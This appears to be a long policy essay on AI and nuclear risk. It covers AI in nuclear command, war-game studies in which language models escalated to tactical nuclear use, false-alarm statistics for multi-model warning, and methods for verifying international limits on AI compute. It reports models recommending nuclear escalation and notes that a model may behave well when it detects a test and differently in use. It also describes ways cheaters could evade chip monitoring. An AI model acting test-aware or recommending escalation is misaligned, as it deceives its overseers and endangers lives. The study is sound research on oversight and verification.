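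There is some evidence that people stop checking when machines set the pace. Ford cites press accounts that Israeli officers acted as a "rubber stamp" for targets suggested by an AI program called Lavender. An operator using the Pentagon's Project Maven could reportedly approve 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. Ford cannot judge whether the accounts are fair, and faster decisions are not necessarily worse. Scharre's example is better documented. In 2003, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, although people were nominally in control.

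The article in AI Frontiers accepts that AI makes nuclear war more likely in other ways. Governments may fear that a rival with better AI would gain a permanent advantage, and they can't count a rival's AI the way they count its ships. In the 1950s Americans wrongly believed they were behind the Soviet Union in bombers and then in missiles, and similar mistakes about AI would be easy to make. The article also says AI-assisted hypersonic missiles have cut the time to respond from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. This claim is weaker, because satellites can still detect the rocket that launches such a missile, and the weapon's manoeuvres matter more than the software that steers it.

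Ford is most concerned about AI in conventional wars between nuclear powers. Software that is good at winning such a war might recommend destroying a command post because the post directs the enemy's tanks. If the post also controls nuclear missiles, the enemy may mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack. This is one of the most plausible dangers because it requires neither malfunction nor deception. Faster targeting also gives commanders less chance to notice the problem. The danger implies that nuclear-risk organisations should consider AI in conventional warfare as well as in nuclear command.

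### The case for using more AI

Mineiro would allow AI almost everywhere in nuclear command, but not in automated launch. A long-range missile generally allows 25 to 30 minutes for warning and response, and faster software could leave more of that time for thinking. People have also made serious mistakes without AI. In 2007 the US Air Force flew six nuclear missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana and left them unattended for 36 hours before anyone noticed they were missing.

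Scharre replied that extra minutes do little good if leaders spend them wondering whether to trust the algorithm. AI also performs badly in situations unlike its training data, so a system might seem reliable for years of peace and then fail in its first real crisis. Engineers improved self-driving cars by putting them on real roads, where some crashed, but nobody can improve nuclear command that way.

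Mineiro and Scharre ended closer together than their opening speeches suggested. Both wanted to use machines for what machines do best, and Scharre accepted AI for recognising mobile missile launchers in images. The main distinction should be between recognising an attack and predicting one. Missile tests and satellite launches are frequent enough to provide data on what a launch looks like, but not on what a mass attack with decoys looks like. No comparable data exist on how a government behaves just before it starts a nuclear war, and Scharre called software that claimed to predict a surprise attack "a terrible application".

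Ford argues more subtly, comparing AI with the short list of prepared options a president has now. With AI, for example, the president might be able to remove a target near a city and immediately see how many lives that would save. This is the right comparison, but nobody has published evidence on how often such a tool would be wrong or whether a president would notice the errors.

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposes using AI to predict how an enemy would react to different American strikes. In a hypothetical example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. The model estimates a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on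 Hawaii. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input among several.

Peters argues that if AI predicts such reactions better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use it. That is reasonable, but nobody can currently test whether AI does predict them better. Meteorologists can check whether it rains on 10% of the days for which they forecast a 10% chance of rain. There is no such record for nuclear crises, so when an AI gives a reaction a 10% chance, the real chance could be 1% or 40%. These figures could still be harmful, because a precise number looks more scientific than an adviser's hunch. A vaguer answer that listed possible reactions and the reasons for each might be more useful and harder to mistake for a measurement.

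### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the best-known early experiments. A language model controlled eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 kinds of action that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran the game with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and started it in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are long out of date, and the researchers warned that the instructions they gave the models had probably influenced the results.

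The most alarming recent results come from *AI Arms and Influence*, by Payne (2026) of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

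In 95% of the games, at least one player reached what Payne calls tactical nuclear use. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Nuclear moves made the opponent back down only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

The widely reported 95% figure probably overstates nuclear use, because it appears to include every action above a certain level, and some of those are only threats, such as a "final nuclear warning". All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulations, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents turned it into all-out war.

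The rules also rewarded escalation. The player who took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Deaths did not affect who won, whereas a real leader would probably not consider it a victory to gain a province and lose several cities.

Payne's most useful finding is that GPT-5.2 was more aggressive in scenarios with a deadline. In those, it reached the tactical nuclear level every time and won three-quarters of its games against the other models, whereas in open-ended games it was restrained and lost every game against them. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain everything. But testing GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have made it look much safer than it was, and a real nuclear crisis is likely to involve severe time pressure.

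The games also give some evidence about Peters's proposal. The models generally predicted one another's moves well, but sometimes failed badly when a rival's behaviour changed. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive, partly because GPT-5.2 had often failed to carry out its threats, but GPT-5.2 chose an extensive nuclear campaign. Software that predicts Chinese decisions from past behaviour could make the same mistake when an accurate prediction mattered most.

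The models look more cautious in a larger experiment. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, varied the country and the wording, and put each version to eight models five times. This produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers. The team came from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that has worked on AI decision systems for the US military, though the results do little to promote such systems.

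GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the different results. Part of the difference comes from the number of decisions in each game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with roughly 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's rules, opponents that kept escalating, and the counting of threats as nuclear use.

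Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often contradicted themselves. A model's five answers to the same crisis question all agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts and something milder on others. A staff officer who asked once would see a confident answer and no sign of the disagreement. Gemini was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee restraint.

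The models' answers also varied with the country they were advising. They recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy between countries. The effect of language is harder to justify. Touchent found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

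None of this shows how often AI would lead to nuclear use in reality. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested people on the same problems, so a headline that called the models more willing than humans to start a nuclear war went beyond Payne's evidence. The host of ChinaTalk remarked that human players also sometimes use nuclear weapons on the last day of a war game. Pranay Vaddi added that some games require this because the designers want to study how a war might end afterwards. Lamparth and colleagues made the closest comparison with humans. They found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China war game, but that game had no nuclear options.

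A real military system would also have its own instructions and documents, and a person would read its advice before acting. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about the overall risk of war. They are good evidence that a model's advice can change with the deadline, the wording or chance, which is a strong reason not to rely on one answer from one model.

### False alarms and the multi-model rule

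Missile attacks, like smuggling in trade data, are extremely rare, so even an accurate warning system could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that one in 100,000 suspicious events is an attack, and that an AI system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm for only 0.1% of harmless events. Out of 10 million events, 100 would be attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be for real attacks.

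Stanislav Petrov reasoned in a similar way in 1983. Scharre recounts that Petrov wondered why the United States would attack with only five missiles, and knew that the Soviet warning satellites were new and might not work properly. He combined the alarm with other knowledge that made an attack unlikely. If a warning system reports only its own confidence, the officer on duty has to do this.

Shaw and colleagues' multi-model rule requires several AI models to agree, with the aim of making warnings more reliable. With three models, the result depends almost entirely on whether they make the same mistakes.

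| System | Attacks detected, out of 100 | False alarms, per 10 million events | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 99 | About 10,000 | About 1% |
| Three models with independent errors | 97 | About 0.01 | More than 99.9% |
| Three models that share a tenth of their false alarms | 97 | About 1,000 | About 9% |

If the errors are independent, the chance that all three models wrongly report an attack is 0.1% cubed, or one in a billion. If all three share a tenth of their false alarms, that chance rises to one in 10,000. For even half of the alarms to be correct, the models could share only about 1% of their false alarms. Real attacks are probably much rarer than one in 100,000 suspicious events, so the share of correct alarms would probably be lower than in this example.

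Warning models are likely to share many mistakes. Since there has never been a nuclear missile attack, their developers would have to train them partly on simulations, perhaps the same ones. The models might also use data from the same sensors, so a reflection or an enemy decoy could cause the same error in all of them. Buying them from rival companies would help only a little. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models from American and Chinese companies whether various countries should seek nuclear weapons, and the answer was almost always no. That may be sensible advice, but it shows that separate companies can produce models with very similar tendencies.

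Independent sensors offer better protection than independent models. A reflection that causes a false alarm on a heat-sensing satellite should not produce a matching track on a ground radar. Hays notes that American warning procedures already require corroboration from independent sensors, and warns that automation could bypass this check to save time. The check could also weaken if one model merges satellite and radar data before anyone sees them, because a single error in the model can then look like confirmation from both.

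The rule makes it more likely that a real attack will be missed, because all three models have to detect it. In the example, the number of missed attacks rises from one in 100 to three. An enemy could also block a warning by deceiving only one model. A country whose weapons would survive an attack can accept this risk, but one that plans to launch on warning may not be able to.

The multi-model rule is still worth adopting. Even when the models share a tenth of their false alarms, the rule removes the other nine-tenths, and officers who see fewer false alarms are more likely to take each warning seriously. But the rule cannot make a warning reliable enough to act on alone. Its main danger is that a president who hears that three systems agree may feel almost certain of an attack when the real chance is closer to 9%. Shaw and colleagues' hope for better warning is therefore realistic only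 if governments measure how often the models fail together and tell leaders the result.

### What evidence would settle the question

Counting nuclear wars won't show how much AI changes the risk of one. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but even if the risk had been 1% a year, there would have been a 44% chance of avoiding nuclear war for those 81 years. If AI doubled that risk to 2%, the chance of ten years without nuclear war would fall only from 90% to 82%. The risk could therefore rise a lot without any visible sign, and people could also worry for decades about a danger that hardly existed.

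Researchers can learn more by studying the steps that might lead to war. The most valuable experiment would give officers and former officials a realistic crisis and let half of them, chosen at random, use an AI adviser that had errors planted in some of its advice. If the people with AI caught the errors and used the extra time to consider alternatives, Mineiro and Ford's case would be much stronger. If they accepted the errors or just decided sooner, the organisations that put this danger first would have far better evidence than they have now. Jensen and colleagues similarly call for experts to respond to their scenarios and for research on how people and models work together.

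Warning software is easier to test. Governments could run several models on recordings of past false alarms, satellite launches and missile tests, and on simulated attacks the developers had never seen. The key result would be how many false alarms the models share, because cutting that figure from 10% to 1% would raise the reliability of an alarm in the example from 9% to about 50%. Governments alone hold most of these recordings, but they could let outside experts with security clearances check the results.

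The hardest evidence to obtain is a record of how AI performs in daily military work. The case of the Chinese ship shows that a serious error can get a long way, but not how often this happens. To find out, investigators would need to know how many intelligence reports AI helped to write, how many of those contained serious errors, and who caught them, along with the same information for reports that people wrote alone. They should also record how far each error got before someone stopped it, because a low error rate would not be enough if the remaining errors were harder to notice.

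## Whether limits on AI could be verified as nuclear limits are

On 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen summit, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed on a rule for military AI: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how the rule will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Either could break it without the other noticing. The promise required very little of either leader. A limit that slowed a country's AI development would be a much greater sacrifice, and no government is likely to accept one unless it can check that its rivals are complying.

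### Safeguards and arms control

Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, finds that AI specialists who borrow from nuclear history often confuse safeguards with arms control verification. Panda wrote the essay with James McKeon, whom the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has described as a programme officer at the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the foundation that funds the Firebreaks project.

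Safeguards check what happens inside a state. The IAEA has to detect missing material soon enough for other governments to react. Its targets for detection time depend on how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon. They are about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

In arms control, states check one another under rules they have negotiated. The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, allowed some of the most intrusive checks. American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the equivalent in Utah, according to *If you can't trust then verify*. The Soviet Union's banned SS-20 missile had the same first stage as its permitted SS-25, so inspectors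 told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026).

Other arms control checks need no visits. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a worldwide network of seismometers, underwater microphones, low-frequency sound detectors and air samplers. This network detected North Korea's nuclear tests even though the treaty has never taken effect.

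An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI would be arms control, but much of the checking would resemble IAEA safeguards on civilian nuclear facilities, because the data centres belong to companies with ordinary customers. This combination has no good nuclear precedent. The five recognised nuclear powers have never had to open their whole civilian nuclear industry to the IAEA. They offer it a list of facilities, and it inspects a few of them.

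Panda and McKeon add that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. In the test-ban talks of 1963, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed on-site inspections because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, observes that these numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The two governments failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

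Panda and McKeon's first principle is therefore to avoid judging verification by the worst case. A government that demands certainty will never sign anything, and will then have to plan against a rival it knows even less about. The nuclear record supports them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures among the strongest nuclear verification systems, although none could rule out cheating altogether.

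### What inspectors would count

Panda and McKeon's second principle is that definitions are tedious but critical. The IAEA's significant quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, have lasted for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change. But measurements of nuclear material are imprecise. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Because of this uncertainty, the IAEA also relies on cameras, seals and inspectors.

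The nearest equivalent for AI is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, applies above 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. Inspectors cannot see operations, so they would have to count chips and the days they run. Dividing the threshold by the useful operations a chip performs each second, and then by the 86,400 seconds in a day, gives the number of chip-days needed to reach it.

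The H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy with a licence, has a theoretical speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Training runs typically achieve around 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. The B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, is more than twice as fast, and its speed doubles again at 8-bit precision.

| Chip and precision | Useful operations per second | Chip-days for 10²⁶ operations | Time with 100,000 chips |
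|---|---|---|---|
| H200, 16-bit | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 2.9 million | 29 days |
| B200, 16-bit | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 million | 13 days |
| B200, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 640,000 | 6 days |

The same number of chips can therefore take a month or less than a week to reach the threshold. A treaty that limited only the number of chips would favour whichever country had the better ones, and inspectors would need to know the model of each chip and the precision of the calculations.

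Better algorithms are a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months. If a country hid 5,000 H200 chips and a dangerous model took 10²⁶ operations to train, the secret training run would last about 19 months, giving informers and intelligence agencies plenty of time to discover it. Two years later, after three halvings, a model of the same ability would take an eighth as much compute, and the hidden chips could train it in ten weeks.

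Negotiators could allow for this by setting the limit well below the dangerous level. A limit set at an eighth of that level would hold for about two years if progress continued at Epoch's estimated pace, and for less time if progress sped up.

A limit on training compute would also need a definition of a training run. Otherwise, a company could train a model to just below the threshold, stop, and call the next stage a new run. It could also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which takes far less compute than developing the same ability from scratch. A sensible rule would count all the compute used to make a model, including the compute that produced its training data, but inspectors would then need records going back years.

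### Finding the chips

A limit on AI training is hard to verify if nobody knows where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore treats locating the chips and checking how their owners use them as separate tasks.

One approach is a registry that tracks each advanced chip from the factory to its owner. It would reveal chips that had disappeared or been transferred without permission. Because so few companies make advanced chips, the records could start at the factory.

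Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, look for ways the United States could check, within about a year, where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. The location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives an answer within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it look closer this way. The smuggler could still extract the secret key that identifies the chip and put it in another machine where the chip is supposed to be.

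Avellar and Grunewald think such checks could later help to monitor an international agreement, but they designed the checks for US export controls, which cover American technology. Under an international agreement, China would also have to register the chips it makes, and the United States and China would both have to account for the millions of chips already sold.

Satellites can help to find unregistered chips. A data centre with 100,000 H200s and their cooling equipment needs roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, and satellites can already spot its substations and cooling units easily. They cannot show what kind of servers are inside, and they would be much worse at finding the 5,000 hidden chips, which would need only about 7 megawatts, an amount that a medium-sized factory can use.

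*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also expects that inspectors would very likely know about the large clusters and that cheaters would use small secret ones. Electricity records would narrow the search, but people may be the best source, because a secret data centre needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might talk. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, lists whistleblower protection among the main mechanisms and warns that self-reporting by developers is no substitute for outside checks. But if a government is cheating, it would also be responsible for protecting the whistleblower.

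### Inspecting data centres

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they could visit it to match serial numbers against the registry, look for unlisted racks, trace the network cables and read the electricity meters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as feasible today and says it has the strongest precedent of any method. However, it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The most demanding level of auditing, with short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

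Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* assesses which of 24 IAEA tools might work for AI. Inventories, seals and cameras have fairly obvious uses in a data centre, but environmental sampling does not. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory can find particles of highly enriched uranium long after a plant has stopped making it. A chip used to train a forbidden model last month, however, looks exactly like one used only to answer customers' queries.

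Inspectors could partly make up for this by accounting for compute as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. They would work out how many operations the chips could have performed since the last visit and compare that number with the work the operator recorded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses how to do this accounting when machines repeat the same operations, which would otherwise distort the count.

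Accounting for computation presents the same problem as accounting for plutonium at the plant. In 30 days, 100,000 H200 chips can perform about 10²⁶ useful operations. If the operator's records account for 90% of that, the missing 10% is about 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold for systemic risk. The gap might come from a secret training run, or from broken chips, idle time and poor bookkeeping. Accounting would catch an operator who secretly used most of a large data centre, but one who diverted a little computation every month could escape detection.

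Inspections also reveal secrets. An inspector who can confirm that a company is not training a forbidden model may also learn how it trains its permitted ones, or where its network is easiest to attack. Daley argues that progress could make this worse, because the AI tools that help inspectors detect cheating in records also help them extract secrets from those records. A government that fears this will share less information, its rival will have more doubts about its compliance, and politicians who oppose the agreement will use those doubts to demand more access.

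### Monitoring what the chips do

Continuous monitoring would need devices inside the data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them would check activity on the chips themselves and also use separate equipment.

A chip could keep a signed record of its work in a protected area that its owner cannot alter, or engineers could add a component that monitors the data passing between the chip and its memory. Either method would detect forbidden work while it was happening, but could fail badly because the owner has physical possession of the chip, a government's resources and years to find a way in. The owner would also worry that the monitoring component was a back door for spying or sabotage. China has little reason to trust a chip designed in California to report on Chinese companies, and the United States would have as little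 reason to trust one from Huawei. Warhead inspectors solved a similar problem by choosing equipment so simple that neither side could hide anything in it, which is hardly possible with an AI chip.

Separate equipment avoids some of this distrust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. The recorder would store a fingerprint of the traffic, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the data later. Inspectors could then rerun a sample of the declared work and check whether it produced the same traffic. A cluster that was secretly training a model would have less capacity for customers, and the shortfall would show up in the accounts. The method does not address undeclared chips.

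Inspectors could also limit how fast groups of chips exchange data, which would severely slow large-scale training but barely affect a chatbot service. Chips that train a model together must repeatedly share updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one full update is 2 terabytes and takes more than four hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second link. A chatbot's answer is a few kilobytes and would arrive almost instantly over the same link.

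Developers can get round this by compressing the updates or sending them much less often. Reinforcement learning is even harder to detect, because the model spends much of its training writing answers for another program to grade, which looks very much like serving customers.

Engineers have not yet built many of these devices, and none has withstood years of attack by a hostile government. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that even the suspicion that someone could defeat chip monitoring might undermine an agreement. Countries could then let rivals see everything their chips did. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it with an electricity meter, but they would lose all the income and services that the chips provide.

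### Checking declared training runs

If a company declared a training run and described it as small, or as meant only for medical research, an inspector could check that description.

1. During the run, the company saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and gives the inspector a fingerprint of each copy and of the training data.
2. After the run, the inspector picks some of the intervals at random.
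3. A computer that both sides trust starts from the saved copy and repeats the training for each chosen interval.
4. If the result does not match the next saved copy, the company has some explaining to do.

If a run has 1,000 intervals and the company has falsified 50, an inspector who repeats 60 of the 1,000 has about a 95% chance of picking at least one false interval. The check uses 6% as much compute as the original run. If the company has falsified just ten, the chance falls to about 45%. The method is therefore good at catching a run that was mostly something else, but weaker at catching a small addition such as a few days of training on data about viruses.

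Computers add large sets of numbers in slightly different orders each time, so repeating a computation rarely gives exactly the same result, even when no one has cheated. An inspector has to allow some difference, and a cheater might hide small changes within it.

The trusted computer is the harder part. It has to hold the company's model and data without revealing them, just as the neutron test for warheads is meant to keep a bomb's design secret. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, proposes running such checks privately in a data centre that both countries have verified. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an account of a workshop on the subject, calls moving confidential information into such a facility a key challenge. The Oxford researchers think countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years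 if they made a serious effort, but countries have made little effort so far.

These checks only test whether a declaration is true. A country that trained a model in secret would not declare it, so the checks are of little use without a good way to find hidden chips.

### Which limits look checkable

The methods complement one another, and an agreement would need several of them. They suit a rule like the one Daley uses as a test case, in which the United States and China each declare every training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it. National laws would require companies to keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint secretariat would compare these records with the lists of chips and ask for access if they did not match. The rule would give each country warning of the other's large training runs without restricting anyone's AI development.

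The declaration rule looks checkable for runs that need tens of thousands of chips. A ban on such runs would be about as easy to check, but harder to agree on and more tempting to break. Daley concedes that even the declaration rule assumes both countries expect to stay roughly level. A country that believed a short lead would give it a permanent advantage would not want to warn its rival.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that fears superintelligence could wipe out humanity, wants to go much further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and dangerous research, while people could still use today's safe applications. The agreement would gather AI chips into monitored facilities, which only one of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a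 GPU* would do. This would make a stricter limit on training much easier to check, because any sizeable group of chips elsewhere would break the rules however it was used.

Restrictions on research look far harder to verify. A few researchers with a small cluster may be able to develop a new training method in secret and then use it on a large, monitored cluster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that inspectors review declared runs for unfamiliar methods and, if the agreement restricts AI-written training data, search for that too. The inspectors would have to recognise ideas they had never seen before, and companies would have to show them their most valuable secrets.

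Software inside weapons is even harder to check. Help Net Security points out that the SS-20 could be identified by its neutrons, whereas a model's code and weights don't outwardly show whether it will escalate a conflict or obey an order. A model may also behave well when it detects a test and behave differently in use. *Verification for International AI Governance* expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. An army would have to let its enemy examine the software that guides its drones, and even then it could install a different version the next day.

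The agreement Bessent described belongs with these. A log could prove that someone pressed a button before an attack, but not that the person understood the decision or had time to refuse. The agreement could still help prevent misunderstandings, but neither country can safely give anything up on the basis of it.

### How scientists prepared for the test ban

Panda and McKeon urge specialists to assemble technical advisers and to do the technical work now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely. The test ban is the best argument for this.

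In 1976, when governments were not close to banning underground tests, the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts. It brought together seismologists from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. They could not negotiate a treaty, so they worked out how a global network would collect and share data. They tested the design in international trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third, much larger trial in 1995. When governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996, they had a tested design for its monitoring system and people in many countries who knew how to run it.

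The Joint Verification Experiment settled a narrower dispute, over American accusations that the Soviet Union had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit that a 1974 treaty set on underground tests. American officials estimated the size of each explosion from seismic waves, which travel more efficiently through the hard rock of the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than through the ground in Nevada. An explosion in Kazakhstan could therefore look bigger than it was.

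In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear test in Nevada, and the next month American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The Americans put a cable in a hole near the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed the cable, which gave an estimate of the explosion's size that did not depend on distant seismometers. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after they signed it.

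Neither effort would have succeeded without leaders who wanted an agreement. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power mattered more than any verification technology. The full test ban has still not taken effect, because countries including the United States and China have not ratified it. But when the politics changed, scientists had already done the basic research, so negotiators did not lose years waiting for it.

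AI researchers cannot take 20 years to develop verification methods, because a method for detecting training runs may become useless the next time companies change how they train. Seismic monitoring doesn't have this problem, since rock carries seismic waves today as it did in 1976. Researchers should start with things that change slowly, such as buildings, power supplies and chip manufacturing. Baker also argues for building an incomplete system early, which would at least reveal its faults before much depended on it.

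Work on verifying limits on AI has begun on a small scale. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. The workshop account describes a tiny field short of money and skilled people, with almost no Chinese researchers working on verification for treaties. That may be changing, as Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues) in November 2026. The paper distinguishes checks based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and calls for research that both countries would trust.

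Governments have moved more slowly. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the planned US-China channel for serious AI incidents was still not operating in mid-November. But Bessent said the two countries would also discuss sharing ways to test advanced systems, which would give their technical staff a reason to meet.

Panda and McKeon end their essay by proposing an "expert verification exchange" and announcing a project that McKeon is starting. Nuclear specialists would bring to such an exchange something few AI engineers have, which is experience of writing definitions that a hostile government would search for loopholes. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), a paper from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, was produced by a team that includes Nikolai Sokov, who took part in the INF and START negotiations for Moscow, and Laura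 Rockwood, the principal author of the model agreement that widened the IAEA's powers of inspection.

### A joint experiment for AI

A trial modelled on the 1988 experiment could begin with one data centre in each country, with perhaps 1,000 chips running openly available models, so that neither side risked important secrets. Each country's engineers would install recorders in the other country's data centre and check the centre's records. A referee would secretly tell the hosts when to follow the rules and when to cheat, for instance by disguising a training run as customer service, connecting unlisted chips or falsifying a declaration.

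The trial would have to be fairly long. Inspectors who caught all of 20 violations might still miss as many as 14% of violations in general. They would need to catch 59 in a row to be 95% confident of missing fewer than one in 20. The referee should include at least as many days without violations, because inspectors who reported a violation every day would also catch all the real ones. A separate team would try to work out from the inspectors' records what the host was training and how. If it succeeded, companies would have good reason to refuse the same equipment in their own data centres.

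The search for hidden chips needs a separate test because it is probably the weakest part of any agreement. A willing country could hide clusters of different sizes among several hundred industrial buildings and give searchers satellite images and electricity records to find them. If the searchers reliably found clusters of 5,000 H200 chips but missed those of 1,000, an agreement could reasonably rely on a limit of 10²⁶ operations but not on one of 10²⁵. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would take about eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations but only about ten months to perform 10²⁵.

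## Whether private organisations can change what governments and AI companies do

A private organisation cannot make a data centre admit foreign inspectors. It could design a joint experiment, find the engineers and perhaps pay for a small version, but governments and companies would have to allow the experiment. Nuclear-risk organisations have needed such permission for nearly everything they have worked on.

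Claims of influence in this field need care, because organisations raise money partly by making them. A claim is stronger if the organisation proposed something specific before the government did it, and if few others were pushing the same idea. It also helps to know which obstacles the organisation's work removed. Even if a government adopts an organisation's idea, little may change.

### Pugwash's proposals to Moscow

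In September 1962, at a Pugwash conference in London, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested a way round the dispute over inspections that was holding up a nuclear test ban. Each country would accept sealed, automatic seismometers on its territory, and the other side would study the recordings. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December and offered three such stations. This was unusually direct influence for an unofficial meeting, but it did not change the result. The two governments still disagreed about the number of inspections, and their 1963 treaty left out underground tests, the only kind the seismometers were meant to detect.

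Pugwash's part in the 1972 treaty on missile defences was slower and is harder to judge. Two American physicists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, argued against such defences at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. Three years later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, angrily rejected the same argument when President Johnson's team made it at a summit in New Jersey. Some Soviet scientists with access to the leadership had accepted the argument by the end of the decade. But by then the Soviet Union was also having technical trouble with its own expensive system, and the United States was starting to build one. Pugwash probably helped Soviet officials understand the argument sooner, but they would have had good reasons to negotiate without Pugwash.

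### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group with a small nuclear programme, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near both countries' nuclear test sites. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it said nobody could verify a ban properly. By July 1986 American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk, about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

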